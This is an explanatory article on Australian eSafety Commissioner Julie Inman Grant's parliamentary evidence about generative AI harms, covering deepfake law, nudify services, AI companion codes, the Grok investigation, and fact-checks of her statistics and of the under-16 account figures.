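# Julie Inman Grant's evidence to the Australian Parliament on generative AI

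## The eSafety Commissioner and how Parliament questions her

Julie Inman Grant is Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the official who enforces the country's online safety law. Between 2024 and late 2026 she gave evidence to committees of the Australian Parliament on the harms of generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Much of her evidence concerned deepfakes, which are images, video or audio made or altered with AI to show a person doing or saying something they did not do or say. She also spoke about "nudify" services, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, and about AI companions, chatbots built to act as a friend or romantic partner. Senators asked how far technology companies obey the law and what her office, known as eSafety, does when they don't.

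Inman Grant began her career in Washington DC, in the US Congress and the non-profit sector. She then spent 17 years at Microsoft, where her last role was Global Director for Safety and Privacy Policy and Outreach, according to eSafety's *Our Commissioner*. At Twitter she set up the company's policy, safety and philanthropy programs for Australia, New Zealand and Southeast Asia, and she also worked for Adobe. The Australian government appointed her on 23 November 2016 and she started in January 2017, according to the Family Online Safety Institute's profile, *Julie Inman Grant*. The government reappointed her for five years in January 2022. The Australian Government's official directory, *eSafety Commissioner*, lists 15 January 2027 as the end of that term, and in October 2026 McConvey (2026) called her the "outgoing" Commissioner in *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*.

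### The powers that matter for generative AI

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so eSafety mostly regulates AI with powers designed for social media and websites. In her evidence, Inman Grant often refers to three of these powers: complaint schemes, transparency notices, and industry codes and standards.

eSafety's *Regulatory guidance* describes four complaint schemes, covering cyberbullying of children, cyber abuse of adults, image-based abuse, and illegal or restricted content. Image-based abuse is the one that matters most for deepfakes. It means creating, sharing or threatening to share an intimate image without the consent of the person in it, and eSafety (2024), in a submission on a bill about sexual deepfakes, counted digitally altered images as well as real ones. After a complaint, eSafety can issue a removal notice, a legal order to take the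 material down. Platforms have 24 hours to comply, half the 48 hours they had before the Act, as eSafety's *Platforms and individuals face tougher rules over image-based abuse* explains.

eSafety rarely uses the formal notice. Under its *Compliance and Enforcement Policy* (2024), staff often ask a platform informally to remove material under the platform's own terms of service, because that generally works faster. eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026), which staff wrote to prepare the Commissioner for a Senate hearing, gives figures for part of the 2025–26 financial year. eSafety received 3,843 reports of image-based abuse in that period. Staff sent platforms 567 informal alerts, and 75% led to removal. More than half of all reports involved threats to share an image, which leaves nothing to take down. Pornography sites that trade in hacked or leaked pictures accounted for most of the failures,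 since many have no contact point and hide where they are hosted.

A transparency notice instead requires a company to report on how it meets the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, either once or every six months. By February 2026 eSafety had given 31 such notices and published seven reports from the answers. Its most recent one-off notices, in October 2025, went to four providers of AI companions. A company can face a penalty of up to A$825,000 per contravention for failing to answer a notice, but not for falling short of the expectations. eSafety fined X Corp A$610,500 over its response to a February 2023 notice. X Corp did not pay, and the penalty case that eSafety filed in December 2023 was still running when staff wrote the 2026 notes. Telegram answered a notice 160 days late and did not pay its fine of A$957,780 either.

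Codes and standards carry the largest penalties. Industry associations draft the codes, one for each of eight sections of the online industry, and eSafety registers and enforces them. If industry submits no code, or one with inadequate safeguards, the Commissioner can impose a standard. One set of rules covers unlawful material, such as child sexual exploitation and pro-terror content, and the other covers material unsuitable for children, such as pornography. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued eSafety Commissioner regulatory guidance for compliance with Online Safety Industry Standard* notes that the standard for "designated internet services", in force since 22 December 2024, covers apps, websites and some companies that deploy or distribute generative AI models. For breaches of the codes and standards, eSafety can ask the Federal Court for a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, roughly as much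 as the office's whole budget, which Women's Agenda's *‘Outragement’* (2026) put at close to $50 million.

eSafety cannot ban a service on its own authority. It can ask the Federal Court to do so, but only if the service has twice failed to comply with a civil penalty provision and poses a significant risk to community safety.

### One deepfake, several powers

Suppose a 15-year-old pupil finds that a classmate has uploaded a school photograph to a nudify website and posted the result on social media.

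The quickest remedy is to have the copy on the platform removed. According to eSafety's *Image-Based Abuse Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (2025), the pupil, or someone acting for them, can complain under the image-based abuse scheme. eSafety would probably alert the platform informally, and if the picture stayed up it could issue a removal notice with the 24-hour deadline. These steps are available however the classmate made the picture.

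Section 75 of the Act, headed "Posting an intimate image" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021), applies to the person who posts, so eSafety can also use it against the classmate. eSafety used it against Anthony Rotondo, an adult who had posted deepfakes of several well-known Australian women, and in September 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay A$343,500 (Digital Policy Alert, *Lawsuit concerning deepfake image-based abuse on online platforms*). A penalty that large against a schoolchild is hard to imagine. The section covers posting and threats to post, so the police would have to deal with a classmate who made the picture but kept it. eSafety (2025) warned schools that creating an intimate image of anyone under 18 is a crime, with or without AI.

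Removing an image does not stop the website that made it. To act against the website, eSafety needs the designated internet services standard, which requires the provider to have safeguards against the creation of child sexual exploitation material. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned the provider of two nudify sites for lacking these safeguards. The sites together drew around 100,000 views a month from Australian users. The provider then suspended certain services in Australia. If the tool is an app that breaks the rules, app stores must also act on it under their own code.

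Even without a complaint, the platform must have systems to detect and remove child sexual exploitation material, whether or not AI produced it, and eSafety can investigate the platform if those systems are poor. A transparency notice could force the company to describe what it does, but would not get any images removed.

Much of this would not apply if the victim were a teacher instead of a pupil. The teacher could still have the picture taken down, and section 75 would still apply to the person who posted it. But the unlawful-material rules cover sexual imagery of children, and eSafety staff acknowledged in their notes that the office could not use them against systemic abuse of adults' images. The rules on age-restricted material keep children away from explicit images of adults but do not stop a service from generating them. Even so, three nudify services left Australia after eSafety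 enforced those rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's June 2026 entry, *eSafety Commissioner issued statement confirming three AI powered nudifying services withdrew*.

### How Senate Estimates works

Senate Estimates is a regular round of hearings in which senators question officials about their agencies' spending and operations. Inman Grant answers to Parliament most often at these hearings. The Australian Senate's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2026), the transcript of the hearing on 10 February 2026, lists officials from fourteen agencies besides the department itself, including the national broadcaster, the postal service and the National Gallery. Inman Grant came with her general counsel and two senior managers.

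The chair, Senator Varun Ghosh, opened by reading out the rules, under which any question about the "operations or financial positions" of a body seeking public funds is relevant. That test is very wide. Senators began the day by asking the department's secretary, Jim Betts, about newspaper articles on a former deputy secretary, the date of an internal email and whether he would hand over a copy. Under the same test, they can ask eSafety about any investigation, any fine and any company it has chosen not to act against.

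However, senators may not ask a departmental officer for opinions on policy. They can ask the officer to explain a policy or say when and how the government adopted it, and the officer can refer a question to a superior or to the minister. Inman Grant is an independent office holder, not a departmental officer, so the wording doesn't quite fit her, but Ghosh read the rule to the whole room without making exceptions. The rule also suits how she describes her job. Biometric Update's *Australia's eSafety Commissioner stands firm in face of US demands* reports that she has told American critics she is "interpreting and implementing legislation" that Parliament wrote.

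The line is not strict. To prepare her for the February hearing, eSafety staff drafted a reply welcoming the government's announcement that it planned to ban nudify apps and offering to help, with no view on what the ban should contain. But for a question about whether her enforcement powers were ineffective, they suggested answering that a 2024 review of the Act had recommended strengthening those powers, "which we support".

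Giving false or misleading evidence is a contempt of the Senate. Threatening or disadvantaging a witness because of their evidence may also be a contempt. An official who can't answer a question immediately can take it "on notice" and reply in writing. At the start of the February hearing, Ghosh announced that the committee had set 10 April as the deadline for those replies.

Officials have no general discretion to withhold information about public spending. If Inman Grant believes that disclosure would damage the public interest, she has to state the ground and specify the harm. The committee can then refer the question to the minister and, if it finds the minister's reasons inadequate, report the matter to the Senate. If the body is independent of ministerial direction, the minister can ask its head to justify the refusal instead. Many of the questions about AI concern live investigations,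 and eSafety staff drafted a reply for these saying that it would not be appropriate to comment. That reply does not identify a harm, so on a plain reading of the order a senator could insist on more. The committee cannot hear the details in private, because Estimates committees must take all their evidence in public.

### Inquiries into a bill or a subject

Parliament also sends bills and broader subjects to committees for inquiry, where Inman Grant can speak more freely. The committee sets out what it wants to examine, invites written submissions, calls witnesses and then publishes a report with recommendations. The Senate's rule about policy opinions applies here as well as at Estimates, but because the law itself is the subject, eSafety can say in a submission where its powers fall short and what it would like instead.

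According to the Parliament of Australia, the Senate asked its Environment and Communications References Committee on 27 August 2025 to examine new rules to protect children online, including the search engine code and the social media minimum age. Submissions were due by 22 September. The committee received 101 submissions and about 3,400 letters that appeared to come from a campaign, and it held three hearings in September and October. It relied heavily on eSafety's submission, which was at least 36 pages long, to describe the law. Inman Grant gave evidence on 13 October and explained that the codes are "drafted by industry for industry".

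Senators had a particular reason to question her about codes. Parliament can disallow a standard, but the Act gives it no such power over a code that industry has drafted and eSafety has registered, so a hearing is one of the few places where senators can scrutinise what a code requires. The committee made no recommendations about the codes.

Requests for new powers come up more naturally in an inquiry than at Estimates. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reported that in November 2026, in a statement marking ten years in the role, Inman Grant called for regulators to have the power to examine independently how platforms and AI systems operate, arguing that company assurances do not establish that safeguards work. Such a request is at the edge of what witnesses are expected to discuss at Estimates, whereas an inquiry into a bill,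 such as the digital duty of care bill introduced in October 2026, is mostly about proposals of this kind.

### What kinds of record exist

Her evidence survives in several forms, and they are not equally good for every purpose.

eSafety publishes its prepared opening statements, and Parliament's website also carries some, such as *Opening statement* (October 2025). They reliably show what Inman Grant wanted senators to hear, but they leave out the senators' questions. They also put the case more strongly than her office does elsewhere. In *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, from February 2026, Inman Grant said that eight technology giants were "continually failing" to stop predators from misusing their services. In notes for the same hearing, eSafety staff wrote about the same report that mainstream platforms were "taking some steps" to improve safety, but that significant gaps remained.

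Hansard, the official transcript, is the best evidence of what both sides said. It first appears as a proof, which can contain mishearings, and the February 2026 proof carries a warning that it is uncorrected. The exact wording of a disputed passage is therefore worth checking against the final version or the video, which Parliament streams live. Committees still cite proofs in their own reports. Either version establishes that Inman Grant made a statement, but not that the statement was right.

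Answers on notice take longer but are usually more exact, because staff have had weeks to check the numbers. The office has also had time to consider its wording, and senators cannot follow up on the spot.

Briefing notes become public through freedom of information requests. They contain talking points, background figures and sections headed "Difficult Questions", with suggested answers. eSafety blacked out parts of the February 2026 set under section 22 of the Freedom of Information Act, which allows an agency to delete exempt or irrelevant material. A later release of sixteen documents, eSafety (2026), has similar gaps. The notes show what Inman Grant was ready to say, but a figure in them became part of her evidence only if she gave it to the committee. Some notes were also carelessly drafted. One in the February set, cleared on 28 January, describes in the past tense a report that eSafety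 published on 5 February, and another gives the first half of the 2025–26 financial year as "Jul 2025 – Dec 2026".

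## Deepfakes and the first warnings about chatbots, 2024 to early 2025

In August 2023, eSafety received its first complaints about students using generative AI to make sexual content and bully other students with it. Inman Grant announced this in eSafety's *New recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*. Her office was also getting a "small but growing number" of reports about deepfake pornography, though she gave no totals. Less than a year later, she appeared before a Senate committee to support a new criminal law on the subject.

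### What the deepfake bill would punish

The Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, introduced the Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill in June 2024. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction* to its report on the bill sets out the main offence: using a phone or internet service to send sexual material that shows, or appears to show, an adult who has not consented. The offence would apply whether the material was real or AI-generated. Prosecutors would have to prove that the sender knew there was no consent or was reckless about it, and a sender who never thought about consent would count as reckless.

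The maximum sentence was six years in prison, or seven if the sender had also made or altered the material, or had already received three civil penalty orders for certain breaches of the Online Safety Act. Existing offences for child abuse material continued to cover images of under-18s.

The government wanted a new offence because the old one covered only "private sexual material", meaning material that carries a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions argued, for example, that the old law would generally not cover someone who puts a victim's face on a publicly available pornographic video, because people have no expectation of privacy in their faces.

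Senator Paul Scarr, the committee's deputy chair and a member of the opposition Coalition, was not convinced. In 2018, the government of the day had explained the old law using almost the same example, a face moved from an innocent picture onto a body in a sexual pose, and had said that the law covered it. Scarr added in *Additional Comments by Senator Paul Scarr* that the Director had cited no court ruling to the contrary. He asked why Parliament could not simply amend the old offence to remove the doubt. He objected to the bill's drafting, but the Coalition supported its intention, as Fletcher (2024) had already told Parliament in *Second Reading Speech*.

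### Her request for powers over nudify apps

In eSafety's *Senate Standing Committee Opening Statement* on 23 July 2024, Inman Grant called criminal penalties "entirely appropriate", but she spent much of her time on the companies that make the tools. She read out advertisements for two nudify apps, one of which offered to "undress anyone instantly", and said it was difficult to think of a purpose for them "outside of the nefarious". She said that only five AI companies, out of an estimated 15,000 in the United States, had reported AI-generated material to the American clearing house for child abuse reports. That comparison is rough, since many of the 15,000 presumably don't make tools that could produce such images.

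Under questioning, Inman Grant told senators there was a "definite gap" in her powers when someone used nudify apps against adults instead of children. According to iTnews' *eSafety makes pitch for more "technical regulation powers"*, she said she would welcome a power to act against apps whose primary purpose is to cause harm, adding, "We don't have a power like that today." She also wanted the power to have repeat offenders' accounts removed. eSafety had told some platforms about roughly 10,000 images that kept turning up on fake accounts, many of them used for sexual extortion, and she said the platforms had not acted.

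She was equally critical of the app stores. She told the committee that Apple's rules forbid pornographic apps, yet when Apple's representatives visited eSafety, "we were able to pull up porn in the room with them there". The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Key Issues* chapter quotes this, along with her view that many American companies "will not act unless it is strictly illegal". That view was one of her reasons for wanting a criminal law, although the bill punished people who share images and placed no duty on app stores.

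Her office also had reservations about the bill. Its written submission (eSafety, 2024) noted that the bill did not cover threats to share an image, although the Online Safety Act already did. Such threats made up about 55% of the image-based abuse reports eSafety received between July 2023 and March 2024. Inman Grant also doubted that prosecutors would often use the seven-year offence for people with three civil penalty orders, because she knew of nobody who had offended more than three times. Noelle Martin, a campaigner who had been a target of deepfake abuse, thought the threshold impractical because eSafety had sought very few such orders.

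### Other witnesses and the result

Several witnesses wanted the bill to go further. Rachael Burgin, who runs the organisation Rape and Sexual Assault Research and Advocacy, asked for it to be an offence to create a sexual deepfake, even one that is never shared, because in her view the harm begins when someone makes the image. Ransley reported in *Survivors and advocates plea for Labor's deepfake image-based abuse laws to go …* that the Attorney-General's Department answered that the Commonwealth has "limited constitutional powers" and that the states usually deal with creation. The lawyer Michael Bradley disagreed. He told the committee that federal terrorism law already punishes people for creating and accessing certain content, and SBS's *Deepfake crackdown should go further and remove 'nudify' apps, inquiry told* quotes him as saying that an extension was therefore not "that much of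 a stretch".

The Law Council of Australia thought the penalties might be too heavy. Comparable state offences carried about three years in prison, half the proposed maximum. It also worried that a ten-year-old who shared a deepfake of a teacher could in principle face the new charge, and it wanted the Director of Public Prosecutions to approve any prosecution of someone under 16. The Australian Federal Police had told the July hearing that they had never used the existing law to charge anyone under 18. The committee said it was disappointed that Google and TikTok were the only technology companies to send submissions.

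The committee recommended that the Senate pass the bill. It also asked the Attorney-General to review the three-order threshold after two years and to keep working with the states on matching offences for creating and threatening. Its fourth recommendation concerned education in schools. None of the four would have given eSafety the power over nudify apps that Inman Grant had asked for. She had suggested that the separate review of the Online Safety Act could consider that power.

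Dreyfus (2024) announced in *New criminal laws to combat sexually explicit deepfakes* that Parliament had passed the bill on 21 August. The law took effect on 3 September. In the Attorney-General's Department's *Government Response to Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs inquiry*, the government accepted all four of the committee's recommendations but only "noted" Scarr's three, which included an independent review of the whole law.

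### Checking the 550 per cent figure

Inman Grant opened her July evidence by saying that explicit deepfakes had increased "as much as 550 per cent year on year since 2019". She said that pornographic videos made up 98% of deepfake material online, and that 99% of that imagery was of women and girls.

The first statistic is wrong, as eSafety's own submission to the same inquiry shows. The submission describes "a 550% increase in deepfake videos between 2019 and 2023" and cites a 2023 report by Home Security Heroes, which Euronews (2023) described as a website that aims to protect people from online identity fraud. So 550% was the growth over the whole four years, and it covered all deepfake videos, not just explicit ones.

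*Online safety in NI*, a 2026 check of the same statistics by the Northern Irish fact-checking organisation FactCheckNI, gives the underlying counts as 14,678 videos in 2019 and 95,820 in 2023. A 550% increase multiplies the original number by 6.5. If that happened every year for four years, the number would be multiplied by about 1,785.

| Claim | Multiplier over four years | Videos in 2023, starting from 14,678 |
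|---|---|---|
| 550% in total | 6.5 | about 95,000 |
| Doubling every six months | 256 | about 3.8 million |
| 550% every year | 1,785 | about 26 million |

The actual counts grew by about 60% a year on average. "As much as" could refer to a single exceptional year only if there was almost no growth over the other three years combined.

The middle row of the table comes from the committee's report, which quoted law professor Rebecca Delfino saying that deepfakes were "doubling every six months" and, in the next sentence, Inman Grant's figure of 550% "year on year". Compounded over four years, these rates give totals that differ by a factor of seven, and neither fits the counts. The committee had eSafety's correct version in the submission but did not use it. The day after the hearing, Inman Grant repeated the error in eSafety's *Addressing deepfake image-based abuse*.

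The correct figure relies on a 2019 count by another company, Deeptrace, later renamed Sensity. The two companies used similar methods, but some of the growth may reflect how thoroughly each one searched.

The 98% and 99% figures match the 2023 report, with small changes of wording. The report's 98% referred to deepfake videos, but Inman Grant spoke of deepfake "material", which would include still pictures such as those that nudify apps produce. The 99% referred to women, and she added "and girls". The report's analysts searched popular pornography sites and sites devoted to deepfakes, so they were likely to find mostly pornography. Deeptrace's 2019 study had similarly found that 96% of the videos were pornographic and that all of those showed women, most of them entertainers. The studies are therefore good evidence that people who publish deepfake pornography videos overwhelmingly target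 women, but not much evidence about what happens in Australian schools.

The eSafety submission included a better measure of how many ordinary adults are affected, which Inman Grant left out of her opening statement. In a survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, 3.7% of the Australian respondents said they had been victims of deepfake pornography since turning 18. The true figure may be higher, because people don't always know that someone has made a fake of them.

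### What eSafety's complaints can show

eSafety received 7,267 reports of image-based abuse in the 2023–24 financial year. That total combines deepfakes with real photographs and with threats to share either, so it can't confirm or refute any claim about the growth of deepfakes. The people reporting were also quite unlike the women in the videos: 68% of reports came from boys and men. The reason is sexual extortion, in which a blackmailer threatens to publish an intimate image, and which mostly affects young men.

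eSafety gave a more specific figure in a June 2025 statement urging schools to report deepfakes. It said that reports from under-18s about digitally altered intimate images had "more than doubled" in the past 18 months, compared with the total for the previous seven years. Four out of five reports involved the targeting of females, well short of 99%.

The wording could mean either that the 18 months brought more reports than the previous seven years combined, so that the running total doubled, or that they brought more than twice as many. The monthly rate would then be more than four times the earlier one in the first case and more than eight times in the second, both much steeper increases than "doubled" suggests. However, the statement included no actual number, so the rise could have been from ten reports to twenty or from a thousand to two thousand. The seven years also include time before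 eSafety opened its national reporting portal in October 2017.

The complaints establish that Australian children were reporting this kind of abuse and that eSafety had more of it to deal with, but not how common it is. Inman Grant suspected under-reporting because school leaders were telling her office about more incidents than it saw in its complaints. But publicity can raise the number of complaints even if the amount of abuse stays the same, and eSafety was running webinars for teachers and asking schools to come forward.

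### November 2024: the X case and the first chatbot warning

Inman Grant appeared at Senate Estimates on 5 November 2024, according to the Australian Senate's proof transcript. Senators asked how much it had cost to fight Elon Musk's company X over a video of a stabbing attack on a Sydney bishop. eSafety had ordered X to remove the video in April and had sought an injunction in the Federal Court, while X challenged the order in a tribunal. Inman Grant put the cost at A$60,000, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *Online safety court battles with X cost Aussies $60,000*. She said the bill would have been higher without a settlement, and that saving taxpayers' money "was part of that equation".

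In her prepared remarks, eSafety's *Senate Estimates opening address*, she gave a different but compatible reason, which was that she thought it more appropriate to wait for the government's review of the Act. She also rejected X's suggestion that eSafety had admitted a mistake. The A$60,000 probably excludes the time of eSafety's own lawyers, because eSafety noted in a later freedom of information release that it cannot accurately calculate its internal legal costs. This dispute was separate from the transparency case against X. Inman Grant later told senators that the transparency case ended with X admitting liability and agreeing to pay A$650,000 plus costs.

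Inman Grant raised chatbots later in the hearing, after an opening address that had not covered them. She said eSafety had learned two months earlier that children in upper primary and lower secondary school "were starting to spend four to five hours a day on sexualised chatbots". She said the children felt addicted and that the chatbots could "manipulate" them if challenged. She wanted parents and teachers to talk to children about how they use AI.

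In July she had mentioned "manipulative chatbots" only in passing, as something that could help predators groom or extort children on a large scale. By November she was worried about the chatbot itself and the attachment a child could form to it.

She gave more detail about the source of this warning a year later, at a public event in Sydney. AMI's *'It's all about emotional manipulation … for monetisation'* (2025) reports her saying that eSafety had heard it from school nurses, who were seeing children "genuinely believing they were in romantic or quasi-romantic relationships" with chatbots. She now spoke of fifth and sixth graders and of five to six hours a day, and placed the first reports around October 2024, although her evidence to senators had pointed to September.

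The nurses' accounts were a good reason to investigate, and eSafety did so, later sending legal notices to four AI companion companies. But the accounts are weak evidence of how many children were affected, because Inman Grant did not say in either version how many nurses or schools had come forward, and school nurses mostly see children who already have a problem.

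## AI companions, nudify services and Grok at Senate Estimates, October 2025 to May 2026

Inman Grant appeared at Senate Estimates on 8 October and 2 December 2025, and on 10 February and in May 2026. Senators spent most of that time on the social media minimum age, the rule that certain platforms must take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. It came into force on 10 December 2025. She spoke about AI mostly in her opening statements or while answering questions about other topics.

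### October 2025: new codes for chatbots

eSafety's October session began after nine in the evening, and the chair asked Inman Grant to keep her opening statement short. She told senators that she had registered new industry codes in September. The codes would require companies to protect children from pornography, extreme violence, suicide and self-harm material, and "the outputs of sexualised AI-driven chatbots and companions". She added the last two words as she spoke, according to the transcript from the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee (2025). The written version that she tabled, eSafety's *Senate Estimates, October 2025* (2025), mentions only chatbots.

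Three of the nine codes were due to start in December 2025 and the other six on 9 March 2026. eSafety explained in January that the March codes created the new duties for AI services, so those duties were not yet in force at the first three hearings.

In February she explained that the codes would require companies to prevent AI companions and chatbots from serving under-18s sexually explicit or extremely violent content, or content about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. In November 2024 she had also warned that children were growing attached to chatbots that manipulated them, which could happen without the chatbots producing any of the listed content.

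She also gave Sora, an app for sharing AI-generated video that OpenAI had released the week before, as an example of a new social media service. Such services could "appear without warning", so she didn't think there could be a fixed list of age-restricted platforms. She did not say whether Sora would be on such a list. To save time, she did not read out a passage of her tabled statement about sexual deepfakes "tearing apart our schools and communities".

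The one long exchange that touched on AI was about her travel. Senator Malcolm Roberts of One Nation, a right-wing populist party, asked about a "secret trip" in August 2024 to a retreat at a remote station owned by the mining billionaire Andrew Forrest. He quoted a report by the news service MLex that she had failed to disclose the trip. Inman Grant replied that 32 AI experts had attended, that she went to learn about AI safety, and that she had recorded the gift in the proper reporting period. She did not have the date she recorded it with her and took the question on notice.

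### December 2025: what the summary left out

The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee publishes a short summary of each day's topics. For October, its *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025-26* (2025) lists the regulation of AI chatbots under the communications department and nothing about AI under eSafety. The December summary lists the "impact of AI agents on mental health" under the department, while eSafety's topics are the age limit, YouTube, the gaming platform Roblox, dealings with social media companies and a letter from a US congressman.

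The Senate's proof transcript for that day nevertheless contains several exchanges about AI. In the first, Senator Charlotte Walker of the governing Labor Party asked whether people appreciated how dangerous social media algorithms were. Inman Grant replied that AI would bring "potential harm on steroids", because it was more powerful and its makers had less control over it. As an example, she described a visit to OpenAI's headquarters, where she and a colleague had discussed age checks and the coming codes. The following week, she said, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica.

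She believed this showed that OpenAI was acting without much thought. By her own account, though, the codes restrict what under-18s can see, so a company could in principle offer erotica only to adults and still comply. This therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI planned to break the codes. She also told senators that the codes would start in May, but the correct month was March.

Senator Michelle Ananda-Rajah, also of Labor, then asked which companies had sent lawyers to meet eSafety and which had sent engineers. Inman Grant said that Google, YouTube and OpenAI were the "most protective". She described Anthropic as "really open and really organised", and said Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, was "pretty open and honest" and had told her it was planning age verification. These are first-hand impressions of how companies treated a visiting regulator, and are weak evidence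 of how safe their products are.

Senator Dean Smith of the opposition Liberal Party raised a newspaper's test of My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat. Two weeks before the age limit began, My AI had told the newspaper that no social media ban was coming to Australia. Inman Grant called this "not acceptable" and said she had met Snapchat the next day. She added that AI could be "much more catastrophic" without the right safeguards. Her colleague Heidi Snell then said she had tried a different question on the same day, and the chatbot had correctly answered that a 14-year-old would have to wait a couple of years.

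After Snell's answer, Inman Grant described the talks with Snapchat as "a conversation and an expression of disappointment", since she had no specific power to make a company fix its chatbot. A wrong answer about a new law is weak support for a warning of catastrophe, but it illustrates a gap in her powers, because the codes deal with categories of harmful content that don't include ordinary factual errors.

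### February 2026: Grok and the limits of the age limit

In February Inman Grant disclosed that eSafety was running two related investigations. One was into xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the other was into illegal content on X, the social network where people can use xAI's chatbot, Grok. eSafety had written to X in January to ask what safeguards it had against the misuse of Grok.

According to the Senate transcript, crossbench senator Fatima Payman asked whether eSafety had a view on X's plan to use Grok to estimate users' ages. Inman Grant didn't give one, and instead discussed the xAI investigation, which concerned the alleged generation of child sexual abuse material in breach of the designated internet services standard. She cited a Washington Post report that xAI had warned people working on Grok to expect violent and sexual material and had asked them to sign waivers, and said, "It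 certainly looks like there was intention there."

That was a strong remark about an open case, particularly as she had not yet seen the documents. A waiver suggests a company expected its workers to encounter such material, not that it intended the chatbot to produce it. The same evening, her officials declined to give senators figures from another set of investigations because disclosure might prejudice those cases.

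Payman also asked what the age limit would do for a 14-year-old. She said it would not stop the child from seeing harmful posts while logged out, or from being bullied or groomed on the messaging and gaming services that the law exempts. Inman Grant did not dispute this. She called the age limit "a form of a circuit breaker" that gave adults time to teach children about algorithms, and said it had to work together with the complaint schemes and the codes. The codes apply up to age 18 and cover AI companions, so a 16-year-old who can join Instagram would still have some protection from a sexualised chatbot. Payman asked why the government had passed the age limit before a digital duty of care, which it had promised 15 months earlier. Inman Grant said the communications minister was "very excited" about the duty of care but gave no date for it.

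By then eSafety was also gathering its own evidence on AI companions. It had sent legal notices to four providers in October 2025, and in March 2026 it reported that 79% of children aged 10 to 17 had used an AI companion or an AI assistant, but only 8% had used a companion.

The first figure is mostly about assistants, the general-purpose chatbots that children might use for homework. Quoting it as the share of children with an AI friend would overstate that share roughly tenfold. Even so, 8% is about two children in a class of 25. Neither figure measures how long children spend with a chatbot, so the findings can't confirm Inman Grant's 2024 evidence to senators about children spending four to five hours a day on sexualised chatbots.

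### The 4.7 million accounts

The longest argument of the February hearing was about the number of accounts that platforms had restricted under the age limit. In her opening statement, Inman Grant said that they had restricted 4.7 million in the first two days, and that this "cannot be considered anything but a stunning success". The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, had used the figure in a media release in January.

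Smith pointed out that only Meta, with 550,000 accounts, and Snapchat, with 415,000, had publicly confirmed their numbers. Together they accounted for 965,000, about a fifth of the total. He asked for a breakdown of the rest by platform.

Snell said eSafety had sent compulsory notices covering ten platforms and added up the answers, which were due by 18 December. Companies faced penalties for giving false information. Staff had also compared the answers with earlier research on how many children used each platform, to check whether the numbers were in the expected range. But the investigations were still open, and Snell said the total was the number of accounts that platforms "informed us that they had deactivated". She could not say how many of the accounts were inactive or duplicates.

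Smith concluded that the figure was unverified and that the Prime Minister should have said so. Inman Grant rejected the word "unverified", saying that the answers were legally binding, that eSafety was testing them, and that she had told journalists in January that the figure was a snapshot and could change. She could not point to the same caution in the Prime Minister's written statement. Smith had the stronger argument. A company's answer under threat of penalty is more reliable than a press release, but eSafety had not finished checking the answers, so "unverified" was a fair description.

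After a break, Smith read out a longer list, which he had compiled from public information.

| Platform | Accounts removed or restricted |
|---|---|
| Snapchat | 415,000 |
| Instagram | 330,000 |
| TikTok | 200,000 |
| Facebook | 173,000 |
| Threads | 39,000 |
| **Total** | **1,157,000** |

Snell said some of these figures differed slightly from eSafety's because the companies had counted on different dates. If they are roughly right, about 3.5 million of the accounts must have been on the other five platforms (YouTube, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick). Senator Sarah Henderson, another Liberal, said the figures did not reconcile. Inman Grant answered, "You might be surprised," and added that some platforms had very large numbers.

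YouTube seems the obvious source of most of the missing millions, although nobody at the hearing said so. Inman Grant had explained earlier that YouTube doesn't delete a child's Google account and only restricts its use on YouTube. If YouTube is the source, a large part of the total would be children who can still watch videos logged out.

Roberts also said that data from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, showed no drop in Australian web traffic around 10 December. Inman Grant doubted that this had any bearing on account numbers. National traffic is a crude test because children make up a small part of it, and a child who loses TikTok may watch something else.

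eSafety took the request for a breakdown on notice and said it might claim public interest immunity, on the ground that releasing the numbers could prejudice its investigations. The dispute continued in the Senate. More than 100 days into the ban, Henderson, in *Debate on Response to OPD re eSafety Commissioner social media accounts*, attacked a "really dubious claim" by the Prime Minister and the communications minister, apparently the same figure.

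In May, Inman Grant told senators that the number of under-16s holding accounts had fallen by 37% by March. The two figures are compatible, because there are only about 2.5 million Australians aged 8 to 15, many of them had several accounts, and a child who loses one can open another. But the number of children with accounts is a much better guide to whether the law is working, and a 37% fall is hard to call a stunning success. The Nightly's *No tech platforms fined under Aussie under-16 social media ban despite verification* reported that one app had let users retry its age check 24 times a day. Inman Grant said that a platform that had allowed repeated daily attempts had since stopped.

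### Jim Jordan's complaints

The other contested exchange in February was about the United States. Jim Jordan, the Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, had accused Inman Grant of censoring Americans and asked her to give evidence. Senator Tyron Whitten of One Nation had been asking since October whether her work could damage Australia's relations with the United States.

In December Inman Grant told him that she would reply to Jordan by letter. Her main argument was that eSafety accepts geoblocking, which hides material from users in Australia but leaves it up elsewhere. She said that her office's actions did not affect what American platforms showed to Americans.

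Jordan wrote again on 30 December, and Whitten read parts of that letter to the February hearing. Jordan alleged that eSafety had "harassed" American companies by pressing them to publish plans for complying with the age limit. He also wrote that eSafety had used concerns about VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, as a pretext to demand worldwide removals in 2024, and might do so again.

Inman Grant replied that the plans were voluntary and that the attached documents showed only polite correspondence. She said she wasn't sure whether the harassment was the part where she "told them to have a lovely weekend". She also said that VPNs raised two separate issues. In the 2024 case about the video of a bishop's stabbing, eSafety had pointed out that geoblocking was imperfect because 28% of Australians used VPNs. Under the age limit, eSafety was asking platforms to stop Australian children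 from using VPNs to get around the rules, which had nothing to do with what Americans could see.

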